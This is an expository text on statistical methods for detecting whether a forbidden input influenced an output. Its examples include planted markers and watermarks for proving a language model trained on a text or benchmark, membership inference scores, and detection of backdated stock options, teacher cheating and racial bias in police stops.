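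An experiment that deliberately exposes a model to a test can at best estimate one of the two probabilities in a likelihood ratio, the probability of the score if the model had seen the test. Estimating the probability of the score if it had not requires the same model trained without the leak, and for a released model usually only the company that made it could train that version. The prior would still have to come from evidence about the model's actual training data.

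## Planted markers that show a source was used

A map publisher can detect copying by drawing a short, named street that doesn't exist. A competitor who surveyed the area wouldn't find the street, so if it appears on their map, they almost certainly copied. The invented street is a *planted marker*, a distinctive, arbitrary item that an owner puts into a source so that its reappearance reveals who used the source.

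A single map containing an invented street can be enough to show copying. An honest appraiser can match an agreed price because the features of the house support a similar figure, but an honest surveyor would almost never draw a street that doesn't exist. Even if half of all copiers noticed the fake and left it out, the likelihood ratio would still be very high.

Differently worded copies can trace a leak in the same way. Suppose a company suspects that one of eight managers is passing memos to a newspaper. It picks three sentences in the next memo, writes two versions of each, and gives every manager a different combination. If the newspaper prints all three sentences, the company can tell whose copy leaked, but not who leaked it, because a colleague may have photographed the memo on the manager's desk. If the newspaper paraphrases the memo, the company can't use the wording to tell which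 copy leaked.

### A random marker with a known error rate

Neither trick has a known error rate. Most people would agree that two surveyors won't invent the same street, but nobody has calculated the chance. The calculation matters more for a language model, because it gives some probability to every string, including strings that weren't in its training data. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) show in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that an owner can put a firm limit on the rate of false alarms by choosing the marker at random.

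Suppose a news publisher picks one of the 1,000,000 possible six-digit codes at random and hides it in a web page's HTML, where a program that collects training data will pick it up but readers won't see it. When a new model comes out, the publisher measures how well the model predicts each of the million codes and ranks them. If the hidden code is in the top 10, the publisher concludes that the developer trained on the page.

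Now suppose the developer never used the page. The model still ranks the codes in some order, perhaps with 123456 near the top, but only ten codes can be in the top ten. The publisher's draw had nothing to do with the model, so it was equally likely to produce any of the million codes. The chance that it produced one of those ten is 10 in 1,000,000, or 1 in 100,000, whichever model the developer ended up with. In general, if the owner accuses the developer whenever the marker ranks in the top k, the chance of a false alarm is at most k divided by the number of candidates.

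The proof doesn't require the owner to know anything about the training data or to train a second model without the page, because the 999,999 unpublished codes serve as the comparison. But the owner has to choose k before seeing the ranking. An owner who tests 200 models has up to a 0.2% chance of at least one false alarm.

The proof holds only if the owner draws the marker at random, with every candidate equally likely, and the draw can affect the model only through training on the marked material.

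An author might try to meet the first condition after the fact by comparing a published article with its unpublished drafts. But the final version is usually more polished, so a model may predict it more easily than the drafts even if it has seen none of them.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the second condition with *Harry Potter*. Suppose J. K. Rowling had drawn her hero's name at random from a list and could just as easily have picked Leo Osborne. A developer then trains a model on data that includes Wikipedia but not the books. The model will still predict the text of the books better with "Harry Potter" in it than with "Leo Osborne", because so many other pages discuss the name she published. A meaningless hidden code avoids this problem, since nobody is likely to quote or discuss it.

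Ordinary *membership inference* means guessing from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data. It has no such limit on false alarms, because nobody drew the text at random from a set of alternatives.

### How often a model has to see the marker

A test for a planted code can have a low false positive rate and still have little or no power to detect that the source was used. If the code appeared only once among trillions of training tokens, the model may retain no detectable trace of it.

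In *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, Wei, Wang and Jia (2024) added a random string to the end of many documents, trained models on them, and tested whether each model predicted that string better than other random strings. Marking more documents made the test stronger, with little gain beyond about 200. Longer strings also helped, because averaging over more characters reduces chance variation. A larger training set made the string harder to detect unless the model was larger too.

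To test a much larger model, BLOOM-176B, Wei and colleagues used hashes that were already in its training data. Hashes are random-looking codes that software computes to identify pieces of data. The researchers could reliably detect a hash if it had occurred at least 90 times in the training data.

Other results are less encouraging. In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (2024), Meeus, Shilov and colleagues put made-up sentences into books and trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on them from scratch. They couldn't detect medium-length sentences repeated 100 times. For longer sentences repeated 1,000 times, their test had an AUC of 0.75, meaning that it would rank a sentence the model had trained on above one it hadn't 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Meeus and colleagues call this reliable, but it would be weak evidence for an accusation based on a single sentence.

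A thousand identical sentences are also easy to remove, and developers routinely delete duplicates from their training data. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) describes traps that differ slightly from one copy to the next. Wei and colleagues also tried replacing letters with characters that look identical on screen but have different computer codes. These marks became harder to detect when several owners used them in the same training data.

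All of these tests require the probabilities that the model gives to particular tokens. Many commercial chatbots return only text, so a reviewer who sees just their outputs can't run the tests.

### Watermarked text

A watermark spreads the marker through a whole text. In a common scheme, a secret random key divides the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, and a language model writes or rewrites the text with a slight preference for green tokens. A second model that trains on this text picks up some of the preference. If half the vocabulary is green, 200 tokens from a model that never saw the text should include about 100 green ones. A count of 130 or more would occur by chance less than once in 50,000 times, provided that the tokens are independent.

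Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, tested this on *fine-tuning*, in which a developer trains an existing model further on a smaller collection of text. A tester who saw only the model's output could detect the watermark if at least 10% of the fine-tuning data carried it. Access to the model's probabilities gave stronger evidence. *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025) proposes that benchmark owners rewrite their questions to carry a watermark before releasing them. Its test also uses the model's probabilities.

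*STAMP Your Content* (Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi, 2025) has the owner of a test write several watermarked versions, publish one and keep the others private. The tester then checks whether the model predicts the published version better than the private ones. The method worked even when each test appeared only once in the training text and made up less than 0.001% of it. But *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang, 2026) reports that, on models that hadn't seen the material, the method could raise false alarms more often than its stated rate.

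Huang and colleagues' own method needs only the text a model produces, so it suits output-only review. The owner chooses 250 pairs of common words at random and has a language model lightly edit the benchmark so that the two words in each pair appear in the same question more often. The tester later asks the suspect model to write 20,000 questions and counts how often each pair appears together.

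If the model never trained on the edited questions, the 250 chosen pairs should look like any other pairs. Suppose 1% of all possible pairs occur together unusually often in the model's writing. A random choice of 250 pairs would include two or three of these on average, and eight or more only about 0.4% of the time. As with the six-digit codes, the probability comes from the owner's random choice of pairs, so the limit on false alarms holds for any model, even if its outputs are not independent of one another.

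Huang and colleagues fine-tuned four models, with between 2 and 9 billion parameters, for three passes over the edited questions. At a 5% false positive rate, the method detected the watermark in 58 of 60 runs. Two rival methods that also used only output text detected it in 36 and 10. When other text diluted the edited questions to 3.3% of the tokens, the typical result was still significant for all four models, but at 0.7% it was significant only for the larger two. They didn't test pretraining, the earlier and much larger stage in which a benchmark would usually make up a far smaller share of the data.

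Rewriting a benchmark can also damage it. According to an automatic judge, 96% of rewritten questions kept their correct answers with Huang and colleagues' light edits, compared with 82% with a green-list watermark on the same benchmark. Some of this difference may come from the editing model. Huang and colleagues used GPT-5 for their own method but a much smaller model for the green-list watermark, because the watermark requires control over token choices that GPT-5 doesn't offer.

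### The order of the questions

The order of a benchmark's questions may serve as a marker even if nobody watermarked the benchmark. If its makers shuffled the questions before publishing them, a model that never saw the file should not systematically give that order a higher probability than other orders. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) therefore compares the probability a model gives to the questions in their published order with the probability it gives to random shuffles, which serve as the unused candidates.

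With 100 shuffles, the p-value can't fall below 1 in 101. To get stronger evidence without millions of shuffles, Oren and colleagues also divide the benchmark into 50 blocks and shuffle the questions within each. They then test whether, across the blocks, the published order is more probable than the average shuffle.

They tried this on a model with 1.4 billion parameters after adding ten test sets to its training data, each between 1 and 100 times. The block test missed all three sets that appeared once. For every set that appeared ten times or more, the p-value was below one in ten billion. In further trials, the threshold for detection was about four copies. Some harmful contamination could therefore escape the test, because Bordt and colleagues found that even four copies can substantially raise a small model's score.

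Oren and colleagues then tested four public models on eight benchmarks and found little sign of contamination. The clearest result was a p-value of 0.001 for Mistral 7B on one benchmark, which they treated as borderline because they had run so many tests. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) reports stronger signs of contamination from the same method. Three models further trained to follow instructions assigned higher probability to the published order of several multilingual benchmarks than to shuffled orders, with p-values below 0.001.

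A result like this is only convincing if the published order really was random. Some benchmark files number their questions or put near-duplicates next to each other, and a model may assign such an order a higher probability than a shuffled one even if it wasn't trained on it. Oren and colleagues suspect that at least 14 of the 57 files in MMLU, a widely used benchmark, have an order that isn't random. The test also requires token probabilities, and it doesn't work if the developer shuffles the questions before training.

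### Long verbatim passages

A long passage can work as a marker even if nobody intended it as one. The first fifty words after a news article's opening could be written in many different ways, so if a model produces exactly the fifty that the newspaper printed, coincidence is a poor explanation. Zhang and colleagues estimate the chance of a false alarm as roughly the number of prompts the tester tried divided by the number of plausible continuations. This estimate is much looser than the limit for random markers because it relies on all the continuations being about equally likely, and nobody can count them.

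The formula still explains why some matches prove nothing. "1 2 3 4" has only one likely continuation, and a model can simply copy a passage that is already in the prompt. Trying a great many prompts is also a problem, because the search can find one that produces text the model never trained on. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) searched for and found a prompt that made Llama 2 13B, a 2023 model, produce a sentence that a basketball player said in 2026.

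Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) raise a more serious objection in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They trained a model, found 50-token passages that it could finish when given the first half, deleted those passages from the training data, and trained a new model from scratch. The new model could still finish up to 40% of the deleted passages. When they also deleted any text that shared five consecutive tokens with a passage, the model could still finish about 1%.

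Liu and colleagues checked a random sample of the surviving passages and found that each had a near-duplicate in the training data, which the deletion had missed because of small differences. Under the strictest deletion, the surviving passages were increasingly simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. In the similar experiment by Bordt and Pawelczyk, the test sequences also came from passages that a model had memorised. Software licences and other boilerplate, which circulate in many slightly different versions, were especially common among such passages.

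Cooper and colleagues reply that a passage should count as training data if a near-duplicate of it was in the training set, and that most of these passages meet that test. The two groups disagree more about what it means to train on a text than about the facts. If a newspaper gets a model to reproduce its article, it has good evidence that the article's wording was in the training data, but the wording may have come from another site that quoted it. If the rule forbids only copying from the newspaper's own site, the output doesn't prove a breach.

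In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned models on damaged copies of a new text, for example with every second token replaced by a random one. Some of the models could then recite the original, although the fine-tuning data contained no long stretch of it. A developer might search that data, find no match and deny using the text, even though every damaged copy came from it. The experiment therefore casts more doubt on such a search as a defence than on recitation as evidence that the text was used.

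Cooper and colleagues propose a matched comparison to account for predictable text. They took 5,000 Wikipedia passages that OLMo 2 32B had trained on and 5,000 from entries dated after its training cutoff. They gave the model 50 tokens of each passage and checked whether it continued word for word. It got the next 10 tokens right for 7.54% of the passages it had trained on and about 1.84% of the later ones, a likelihood ratio of only about 4. For the next 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, a ratio of about 18. The true ratio is probably much higher, because the 0.04% comes from a single passage that the model turned out to have seen before.

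Zhang and colleagues would object that the later passages are not a random draw from the same set. They may describe events missing from the model's training data, which would make them harder to predict and the 1.84% too low. Cooper and colleagues accept that their error rate is reliable only to the extent that the two groups match. The problem should matter less for long passages, since a difference in topic is unlikely to produce an exact match of fifty tokens in a row.

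### What a marker cannot settle

The owner of a source has to plant a marker before anyone copies the source. A publisher whose articles have been online for years can't add a marker to the copies that developers have already collected. It has to rely on question order or long passages instead.

If the marker doesn't appear, the reviewer learns very little, because the developer may have filtered the marker out or the model may not have retained it. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites estimates that language models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of the sequences in their training data.

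Cooper and colleagues show that much of the evidence that a model trained on a book can stay hidden from someone who sees only outputs. They compared *The Da Vinci Code*, which Llama 3.1 70B had trained on, with a later book by the same author, after removing the later book's quotations from older works. The model gave passages covering 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* a higher probability than anything in the later book. But a tester with 100,000 attempts at each passage could expect to see only 12.3% of the novel word for word. For the least probable of the memorised passages, the tester might need more than 10²¹ attempts. Another novel in the training data, *Killer Instinct*, showed almost no sign of training even in the probabilities.

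A marker that appears in an output shows that the source influenced that output, but the reviewer often cares about a different one. A mapmaker who copied one invented street may have surveyed the rest of the town himself. A model that recites a benchmark's hidden code has seen the file, but it might have answered the questions correctly anyway, as Claude Opus 4.6 did with most of the leaked BrowseComp questions that Anthropic reran. Some outputs also have no room for a marker. A jury can only convict or acquit, so a marker planted in a barred confession could not show up in the verdict.

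## Patterns in records of past human decisions

An analyst studying decisions made years ago can't plant a marker in what the decision-makers read or randomly choose who receives a forbidden input, and must rely on existing records. Those records may include a group that had no opportunity to use the forbidden input, or a rule change that removed the opportunity. Either can substitute for a controlled comparison in which the forbidden input is absent.

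### Stock options with convenient dates

A stock option gives an executive the right to buy a share later at a fixed price. Companies usually set that price at the market price on the grant date, so an option granted when the shares cost $30 is worth more than one granted when they cost $40. Whoever chooses the date is supposed to do so without knowing later prices. In *backdating*, a committee meets in June, sees that the shares were cheapest in April, and records an April date. The forbidden input is the price movement between April and June, and the output is the recorded date.

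Lie (2004), in *On the timing of CEO stock option awards*, looked for signs of hindsight in 5,977 option grants to chief executives of US companies between 1992 and 2002. He calculated *abnormal returns*, the part of a share's rise or fall that market-wide movements don't explain. For the 1,668 grants he could classify as unscheduled, the average abnormal return was about −3% over the thirty trading days before the grant and almost +4% over the thirty days after. For the 1,426 grants made around the same date each year, the averages were only about −1% and +1%.

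Both hindsight and foresight would produce this pattern. Without falsifying a date, an executive who knows that good results are coming can press for a grant before the announcement, or hold back good news until after a grant. To separate hindsight from foresight, Lie examined the part of the returns that market-wide movements did explain. Executives know things about their own company that investors don't, but they have no obvious way of knowing what the whole market will do next week. Someone who picks a date in hindsight can take advantage of both company-specific and market-wide movements.

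Lie compared each grant date with five random dates for the same company, between one and six months away. Unscheduled grants tended to come just after market movements had lowered the share price and just before they raised it. For each extra percentage point of market-driven return over the two days after a date, the odds that it was the grant date rose by about 3.6%. This effect is too small to detect in a single grant, and when each year's unscheduled grants were tested separately, it was significant at the 1% level in only one year. Market-driven returns had no significant effect on the timing of scheduled grants made within a day of the previous year's date, where there was almost no freedom to choose the date.

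The evidence that grant dates were chosen with hindsight was indirect, since some executives may be able to forecast the market. It was also unclear whether backdating broke the companies' own rules, because the option plans Lie read did not expressly forbid setting a grant date earlier than the decision to grant the options. The US Securities and Exchange Commission later treated backdating as fraud when a company failed to record the hidden discount as an expense.

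### What the reporting rule changed

Before 29 August 2002, executives could often wait until 45 days after the end of the company's financial year to report a stock option grant to the SEC. From that date they had to report within two business days. The new rule made choosing a grant date in hindsight much less useful, but it didn't prevent executives from timing grants ahead of news they expected. An executive who expects good news on Thursday can still arrange a grant on Wednesday and report it on time. But he has to report it by Friday, so he can't wait a month to see how the shares move before choosing Wednesday as the grant date.

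*Does backdating explain the stock price pattern around executive stock option grants?* (Heron and Lie, 2006) compared 1,647 unscheduled grants from just before the rule with 1,578 from after it, all at large companies. The average abnormal fall in stock price over the thirty days before a grant shrank from 5.61% to 1.03%, and the rise over the thirty days after a grant shrank from 3.67% to 0.99%. The rule gave executives no obvious reason to stop if they had mainly been using foresight.

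Something other than the rule, such as the scandals at Enron and WorldCom, might have made executives more cautious in 2002. Heron and Lie therefore also compared grants made after the rule by how quickly executives reported them, which they could do because many executives missed the deadline.

| Trading days between grant and report | Grants | Abnormal return, 30 days before | Abnormal return, 30 days after |
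|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 670 | −0.35% | +0.27% |
| 2 | 1,857 | −1.18% | +1.85% |
| 3 | 546 | −1.81% | +2.57% |
| More than 3 | 663 | −3.14% | +7.31% |

Neither figure in the first row is distinguishable from zero. Heron and Lie argue that if foresight explained the pattern, it should not depend on the reporting delay. One weakness of this comparison is that companies chose how quickly to report. A company with careful lawyers might report at once and also refuse to time its grants around good news.

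The timing of the price changes fits grant dates chosen with hindsight better than it fits the explanation that some companies had careful lawyers. When executives reported two days after the grant, prices fell on the grant date and rose most sharply the next day. Someone who chose the date just before reporting could have seen about that much of the price movement. When executives took longer than three days to report, the pattern stretched over weeks. Hindsight doesn't explain why shares in the two-day group also rose by 0.26% on the third day, after the report had gone in. Heron and Lie suggest that investors saw the report and bought the shares, but they found no clear increase in trading that day.

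Even with the rule in place, the pattern appeared at smaller companies, where the abnormal rise averaged 3.85% over the thirty days after a grant. The earlier sample included no such companies, so it can't show how much larger the rise would have been without the rule.

### From a share of grants to one grant

*What Fraction of Stock Option Grants to Top Executives Have Been Backdated* (Heron and Lie, 2009) estimates how many grants were manipulated, using data on 39,888 grants at 7,774 companies between 1996 and 2005. For each grant, Heron and Lie subtracted the stock's return over the twenty trading days before the grant from its return over the twenty trading days after. If nobody times grants, about half of these differences should be negative.

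Suppose that a fraction p of grants are manipulated and that all of those have a positive difference. The other grants have a negative difference half the time, so the fraction of negative differences, q, is

q = 0.5 × (1 − p), which gives p = 1 − 2q.

About 43% of the differences were negative, and the exact figure gives an estimate that 13.6% of grants were manipulated. As a check, the same calculation gives only 0.3% for grants that executives reported within a day, which nobody could have backdated by more than a day. The low result also suggests foresight, or a habit of granting options after a price fall, contributes little to the estimate.

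The 50% assumption is slightly conservative. When Heron and Lie replaced the grant dates with random ones, 48% of the differences were positive. If 52% of honest grants have a negative difference, the estimate rises from 13.6% to about 17%. The estimate may also be too low because backdating doesn't always leave a positive difference over twenty days. If a price has climbed for two months, a committee can gain by choosing a date one month back, even if the difference is negative because the price rose faster before that date than after it.

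For unscheduled grants priced at market, the estimate was 23.0% before the reporting rule and 10.0% afterwards. After the rule, the estimate was 7.0% for grants reported on time and 19.9% for those reported late.

These percentages are weak evidence about whether any particular grant was manipulated. Among 1,000 grants from the group with the 23.0% estimate, the method's assumptions imply that all 230 manipulated grants have a positive difference, and so do 385 of the 770 unmanipulated ones. A grant with a positive difference therefore has a 37% chance of being manipulated. A positive difference has a likelihood ratio of only 2, because half of the unmanipulated grants also have one.

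Positive differences for all of a company's last ten grants would be stronger evidence. If honest differences were independent, the likelihood ratio for a company that manipulated every grant, compared with an honest one, would be about 1,000. But Heron and Lie estimate that 29.2% of companies manipulated at least one grant and conclude that those companies did not manipulate all of them, so even a long run of suspicious dates would not show which ones were false. Investigators with access to a company could identify the false dates. Heron and Lie recount that investigators at Mercury Interactive identified 49 cases of backdating between 1996 and 2002.

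### Altered answers in Chicago classrooms

Teachers can raise their pupils' test scores by correcting the answer sheets or giving out the answers. The forbidden input is the teacher's knowledge of the right answers, which should not affect what appears on a pupil's sheet. Jacob and Levitt, in *Rotten Apples* (2003), looked for such cheating in Chicago's public schools. They had the answers that pupils in grades three to seven gave to each question on an annual multiple-choice test between 1993 and 2000. They didn't have the answer sheets, so they couldn't look for erasures.

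They combined two signs of cheating. The first is an unusual swing in scores. A class whose answers someone has corrected should do surprisingly well that year and surprisingly badly the next, when the same pupils sit the test without help. Jacob and Levitt ranked every class by its average gain, from 0 for the smallest to 1 for the largest, and calculated

swing = (rank of this year's gain)² + (1 − rank of next year's gain)².

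A class whose gain ranks at 0.95 this year and 0.05 next year has a swing of about 1.8. If next year's gain is average instead, the swing is about 1.15, and this year's large gain might be the work of a good teacher whose pupils keep what they have learned.

The second sign is a suspicious pattern of answers. Jacob and Levitt first estimated how likely each pupil was to choose each option on every question, given the pupil's background and scores in other years. They then measured four things:

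- how improbable the most unusual block of identical answers to consecutive questions was;
- how closely the pupils' answers agreed across the whole test;
- whether that agreement was concentrated in a few questions;
- how often pupils missed easy questions and got hard ones right.

A teacher in a hurry might fill in the same six answers for half the class, which the first measure should catch. A more careful teacher might change answers to scattered questions, which would leave no block of identical answers but still make the students' answers too similar.

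Suspicious answers and large score swings can each occur without cheating, so Jacob and Levitt's argument depends on how often they occur together. If the two were unrelated, only two or three of every 1,000 class results on a subject test would be in the top 5% for both. In Chicago, more than ten were. Among most classes, large swings became only slightly more common as suspicious answers increased, but among the classes with the most suspicious answers, they suddenly became much more common.

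Jacob and Levitt estimated how many classes had cheated by extending the slight trend among ordinary classes into that extreme group and counting the excess. They estimated that cheating affected 1.1% to 2.1% of classes on a given subject test, depending on the cutoffs, and 3.4% to 5.6% on at least one of the four tests each year.

The estimate assumes that the relationship between the two signs in honest classes stays the same at the extremes. Legitimate causes could break that assumption. For example, a teacher might spend months on fractions, and the pupils might then all get the same questions right. But the questions on which suspected classes agreed most were no more likely to test a single skill than the questions on which other classes agreed most. Jacob and Levitt also formed imaginary classes from pupils who had never been taught together, and the method detected no cheating in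 them.

Researchers tested the cheating detector's power by altering students' answers in real data. When they corrected three consecutive answers for a quarter of a class, it detected the change 4% of the time. When they corrected six consecutive answers for half the class, it detected just over half of the cases, but only 34% if the corrected answers were scattered. Many cheating classes had such small score gains to begin with that cheating only raised them to ordinary levels. An influenced valuation can pass a check on its size for the same reason.

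Jacob and Levitt simulated an equally successful honest teacher by giving half the class six more correct answers, mostly on the easier questions, and letting some of the gain last into the next year. The detector flagged this class 2% of the time. A flag is therefore at least 25 times as likely for a crude cheat as for such a teacher. That figure depends on how closely the simulations match real cheating and real teaching, which can't be determined from the records alone.

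### The retest

In spring 2002, Chicago's school authorities let Jacob and Levitt help choose classes to retest. *Catching Cheating Teachers* (Jacob and Levitt, 2002) reports the results for 117 classes. Three to four weeks after the original test, specially trained staff gave the pupils a different version and guarded the answer sheets. The retest produced a second score for the same pupils under conditions that prevented their teachers from helping, which a reviewer who sees only final outputs normally lacks.

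One component of the detector couldn't be used because it needed the following year's scores, which didn't exist yet. Of the 117 classes, 51 had both suspicious answers and large gains. Another 21 had suspicious answers without large gains, which might mean that a weak teacher had cheated to hide poor results. Four had been reported in anonymous tips. For comparison, 17 classes had large gains without suspicious answers, and 24 were chosen at random.

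The table gives average changes in the test's standard score units. A typical pupil gains about 15 in a year.

| Classes | Reading: gain on original test | Reading: change on retest | Maths: gain on original test | Maths: change on retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious answers, large gains | 28.8 | −16.2 | 30.0 | −10.7 |
| Suspicious answers only | 16.6 | −8.8 | 17.3 | −10.5 |
| Large gains only | 20.6 | +0.5 | 28.8 | −3.3 |
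| Random draw (both subjects combined) | 14.5 | −2.3 | 14.5 | −2.3 |

The comparison classes matter because scores could fall on a retest for innocent reasons. Pupils may have tried less hard because staff told them the retest wouldn't count, and classes that did exceptionally well the first time had probably been a little lucky. The maths results are the fairer test of whether luck explains the drop, since the suspected and unsuspected classes with large gains had initially improved by almost the same amount. The suspected classes still lost about three times as much on the retest.

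The two groups overlap somewhat, which the averages don't show. Over 80% of the most suspicious classes lost more than seven points in reading, while no class in the unsuspected group with large gains did. The rest of the most suspicious classes lost no more than the worst of the unsuspected ones, so they couldn't be distinguished by a retest. In maths, the most suspicious classes kept an above-average gain of 19.3 points even on the retest. Jacob and Levitt think the detector wrongly flagged some classes with large real gains, because without the next year's scores it gave too much weight to a good result.

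The retest provides less evidence about the cases the detector missed. None of the four classes with anonymous tips would have counted as suspicious under the detector's criteria, yet their reading scores fell by 6.8 points on average. Four classes are too few to estimate a rate. The 24 randomly drawn classes also provide little evidence about a kind of cheating that might affect one class in twenty.

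The retest data also suggest how to improve the detector. Classes in the top 1% for suspicious answers lost about 14 points more than those below the top 10%, while the classes in between lost only about a third as much. A reviewer with a limited budget would therefore do well to focus on the top 1%. Of the four measures of suspicious answers, missing easy questions while getting hard ones right was by far the best predictor of a drop in scores on the retest.

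The school authorities opened investigations into 29 classes. A lower score on the retest could show that the first score was too high, but not who had raised it. The patterns don't reveal whether a teacher altered the sheets, read out answers or taught the exam passages in advance. At two schools, Jacob and Levitt suspected the administrators.

### Police searches and the outcome test

In a traffic stop, the forbidden input is the driver's race. No one can repeat the stop with the driver's race hidden from the officer, so there is no equivalent of the Chicago retest. But police records often show which drivers an officer searched, their race, and whether the officer found drugs, weapons or other contraband.

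The *outcome test* compares the *hit rate*, the share of searches that find contraband, between groups. If officers search black drivers on weaker suspicion than white drivers, fewer of those searches should find contraband, so a lower hit rate for black drivers looks like evidence that officers hold them to a harsher standard.

But hit rates can differ even when officers apply the same standard to everyone. Suppose each white driver has either a 5% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, and each black driver has either a 5% or a 50% chance. If officers search every driver with at least a 10% chance, they will find contraband in 75% of their searches of white drivers and 50% of their searches of black drivers. The outcome test would wrongly indicate discrimination.

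The test goes wrong because a hit rate is an average over everyone above the threshold. To compare thresholds, a reviewer would have to look at the drivers who only just met them, but the reviewer can't identify those drivers from the records. Economists call this *infra-marginality*.

The outcome test can also miss discrimination. Suppose officers search white drivers only if their risk of carrying contraband is above 40%, but search black drivers if it is above 10%. The white drivers have risks of 5%, 30% or 50%, so officers search only the last group and have a hit rate of 50%. The black drivers have risks of 5%, 20% or 80%, with equal numbers at 20% and 80%. Officers search both of those groups, and their hit rate is again 50%. Because the hit rates are equal, the outcome test doesn't detect that officers search black drivers with a 20% risk but not white drivers with a 30% risk.

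### Estimating the threshold

*The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2017) proposed a *threshold test*, which uses the search rate as well as the hit rate. It jointly estimates how risk varies among the drivers in each group and how high the risk must be before officers search.

A simplified version shows how this is possible. Suppose the share of drivers in a group whose risk exceeds r is (1 − r)ᵏ, where a larger k means fewer high-risk drivers. If officers search everyone above a threshold t, then

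search rate = (1 − t)ᵏ, and

hit rate = t + (1 − t) / (k + 1).

The reviewer can solve for the two unknowns, k and the threshold, using the two observed rates for each group. Suppose officers search 13.4% of white drivers and 65.6% of black drivers and find contraband in 28% of searches in each group. (These search rates are unrealistically high, to keep the arithmetic simple.) The only solution is a k of 9 and a threshold of 20% for white drivers, and a k of 4 and a threshold of 10% for black drivers. The threshold for black drivers is therefore half the threshold for white drivers, even though the hit rates are equal.

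A different assumed curve could give different thresholds from the same four rates. Simoiu and colleagues used a more flexible curve. It has too many unknowns to solve for one police department at a time, so they estimated many departments together and assumed that the departments shared some features. Applied to traffic stops in North Carolina, their test indicated that officers searched black and Hispanic drivers at lower levels of risk than white drivers. They also found that infra-marginality could make the outcome test misleading on real data.

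The test assumes that officers judge risk accurately and search whenever the risk exceeds a fixed level. If they systematically overestimate the risk that black drivers pose, the estimated threshold will be lower for black drivers even though the officers believe they apply one standard.

Using the same search threshold for every race wouldn't prove that race had no influence. An officer might treat race itself as a sign of risk, then search everyone whose risk he puts above 10%. He would pass the threshold test even though race influenced his decisions. A rule that requires the same standard of suspicion for every race therefore needs a different test from a rule that forbids any use of race.

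In the simplified example, if officers had used the 20% threshold for everyone, they would have searched 41% of black drivers instead of 65.6%. About 38% of the searches of black drivers therefore happened only because of the lower threshold. The records can't show which searches those were, so a court judging one driver's search would need other evidence.

### Stops in daylight and darkness

The threshold test begins after an officer has stopped a driver, so it can't detect bias in the choice of whom to stop. To detect that bias, a reviewer would ideally know who was on the road and who was breaking traffic laws, but police records contain only the drivers officers stopped.

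The darkness comparison relies on the fact that officers can see a driver's race less easily at night. It compares stops at the same time of day in different seasons. At 6.45 in the evening it may be light in June and dark in December, but many of the same people are driving home from work. If race influences whom officers stop, black drivers should make up a larger share of stops in daylight than after dark.

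Suppose black drivers account for 300 of 1,000 stops at a given hour in the season when it is light and 250 of 1,000 in the season when it is dark. If the true shares were equal, a gap at least this large in either direction would arise by chance only about 1% of the time. A reviewer doesn't need to know what share of drivers on the road were black, as long as it was the same in both seasons.

*Testing for Racial Profiling in Traffic Stops from Behind a Veil of Darkness* (Grogger and Ridgeway, 2006) introduced the method and found little evidence of profiling in Oakland, California. *A Large-Scale Analysis of Racial Disparities in Police Stops Across the United States* (Pierson, Simoiu and colleagues, 2020) applied it to records from many parts of the country and found that black drivers made up a smaller share of drivers stopped after dark, which suggests that race influenced stops.

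The drivers on the road may differ between summer and winter, for example because of holidays. Comparing the weeks just before and just after the clocks change reduces this problem, since the same hour can be light one week and dark the next. Officers may also look for different offences at night, such as broken headlights, and some groups may be more likely to drive older cars.

Finding no difference is harder to interpret, because darkness hides race only partly. Street lights may still let an officer see the driver. The officer may also rely on a proxy that stays visible at night, such as the make of the car or the neighbourhood. If the officer uses that proxy to stop the same drivers in daylight and in darkness, the comparison will show no difference, however strongly the proxy is related to race.

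## Testing released AI models for memorised material

The daylight comparison works only if the drivers on the road are otherwise alike in both seasons. Someone who suspects that a released language model was trained on a particular text must similarly compare that text with others that the model can't have seen but that are otherwise alike. If the owner hid a randomly chosen code in the text before publishing it, the tester can compare that code with the ones that weren't chosen. Most articles and benchmarks contain no such code, so the tester has to find comparison texts elsewhere.

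### Scoring a text and setting a threshold

Membership inference starts with a score for how well the model predicts the text. One common score is *perplexity*, which is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the text's tokens. For example, a model that gives every token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4. Training on a text usually raises the probabilities of its tokens, which lowers the perplexity, so low perplexity is a possible sign that the model has seen the text.

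The tester then sets a threshold by scoring texts that he believes the model hasn't seen. Suppose a newspaper collects 100 such articles and finds that five have a perplexity below 8. It treats anything below 8 as training data, which gives an estimated false positive rate of 5%. The article it is worried about has a perplexity of 6, so the newspaper concludes that the model trained on it.

But some texts are easy to predict. A weather report full of stock phrases would have a low perplexity even in a model that was never trained on it. Researchers have designed other scores to reduce this problem. *Min-K%* averages only the least probable tokens, because even an easy text usually contains a few that a model is unlikely to predict unless it was trained on the text. *Provable Joint Decontamination for Benchmarking Multiple Large Language Models* (Liu, Zeng and Wei, 2026) describes a refinement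 called Min-K%++, which also adjusts for how the model spread its probability over the alternatives at each point. A third score adjusts for how much the compression program zlib can shrink the text.

Researchers often summarise a score's accuracy by its AUC, the share of pairs of one seen and one unseen text in which the seen text scores higher. Suppose three seen texts score 9, 6 and 4, where a higher score is stronger evidence that a text was seen, and three unseen texts score 7, 3 and 2. The seen text scores higher in seven of the nine pairs, so the AUC is 7/9, or about 0.78. Perfect separation gives an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5 on average.

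The simplest scores do barely better than chance on single documents. Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026) tested them in *Uncovering the Tells*, using open models whose training data is public. A score equivalent to perplexity had an AUC of 0.589 and Min-K% had 0.580, where 0.5 is chance. The zlib score did better, at 0.771.

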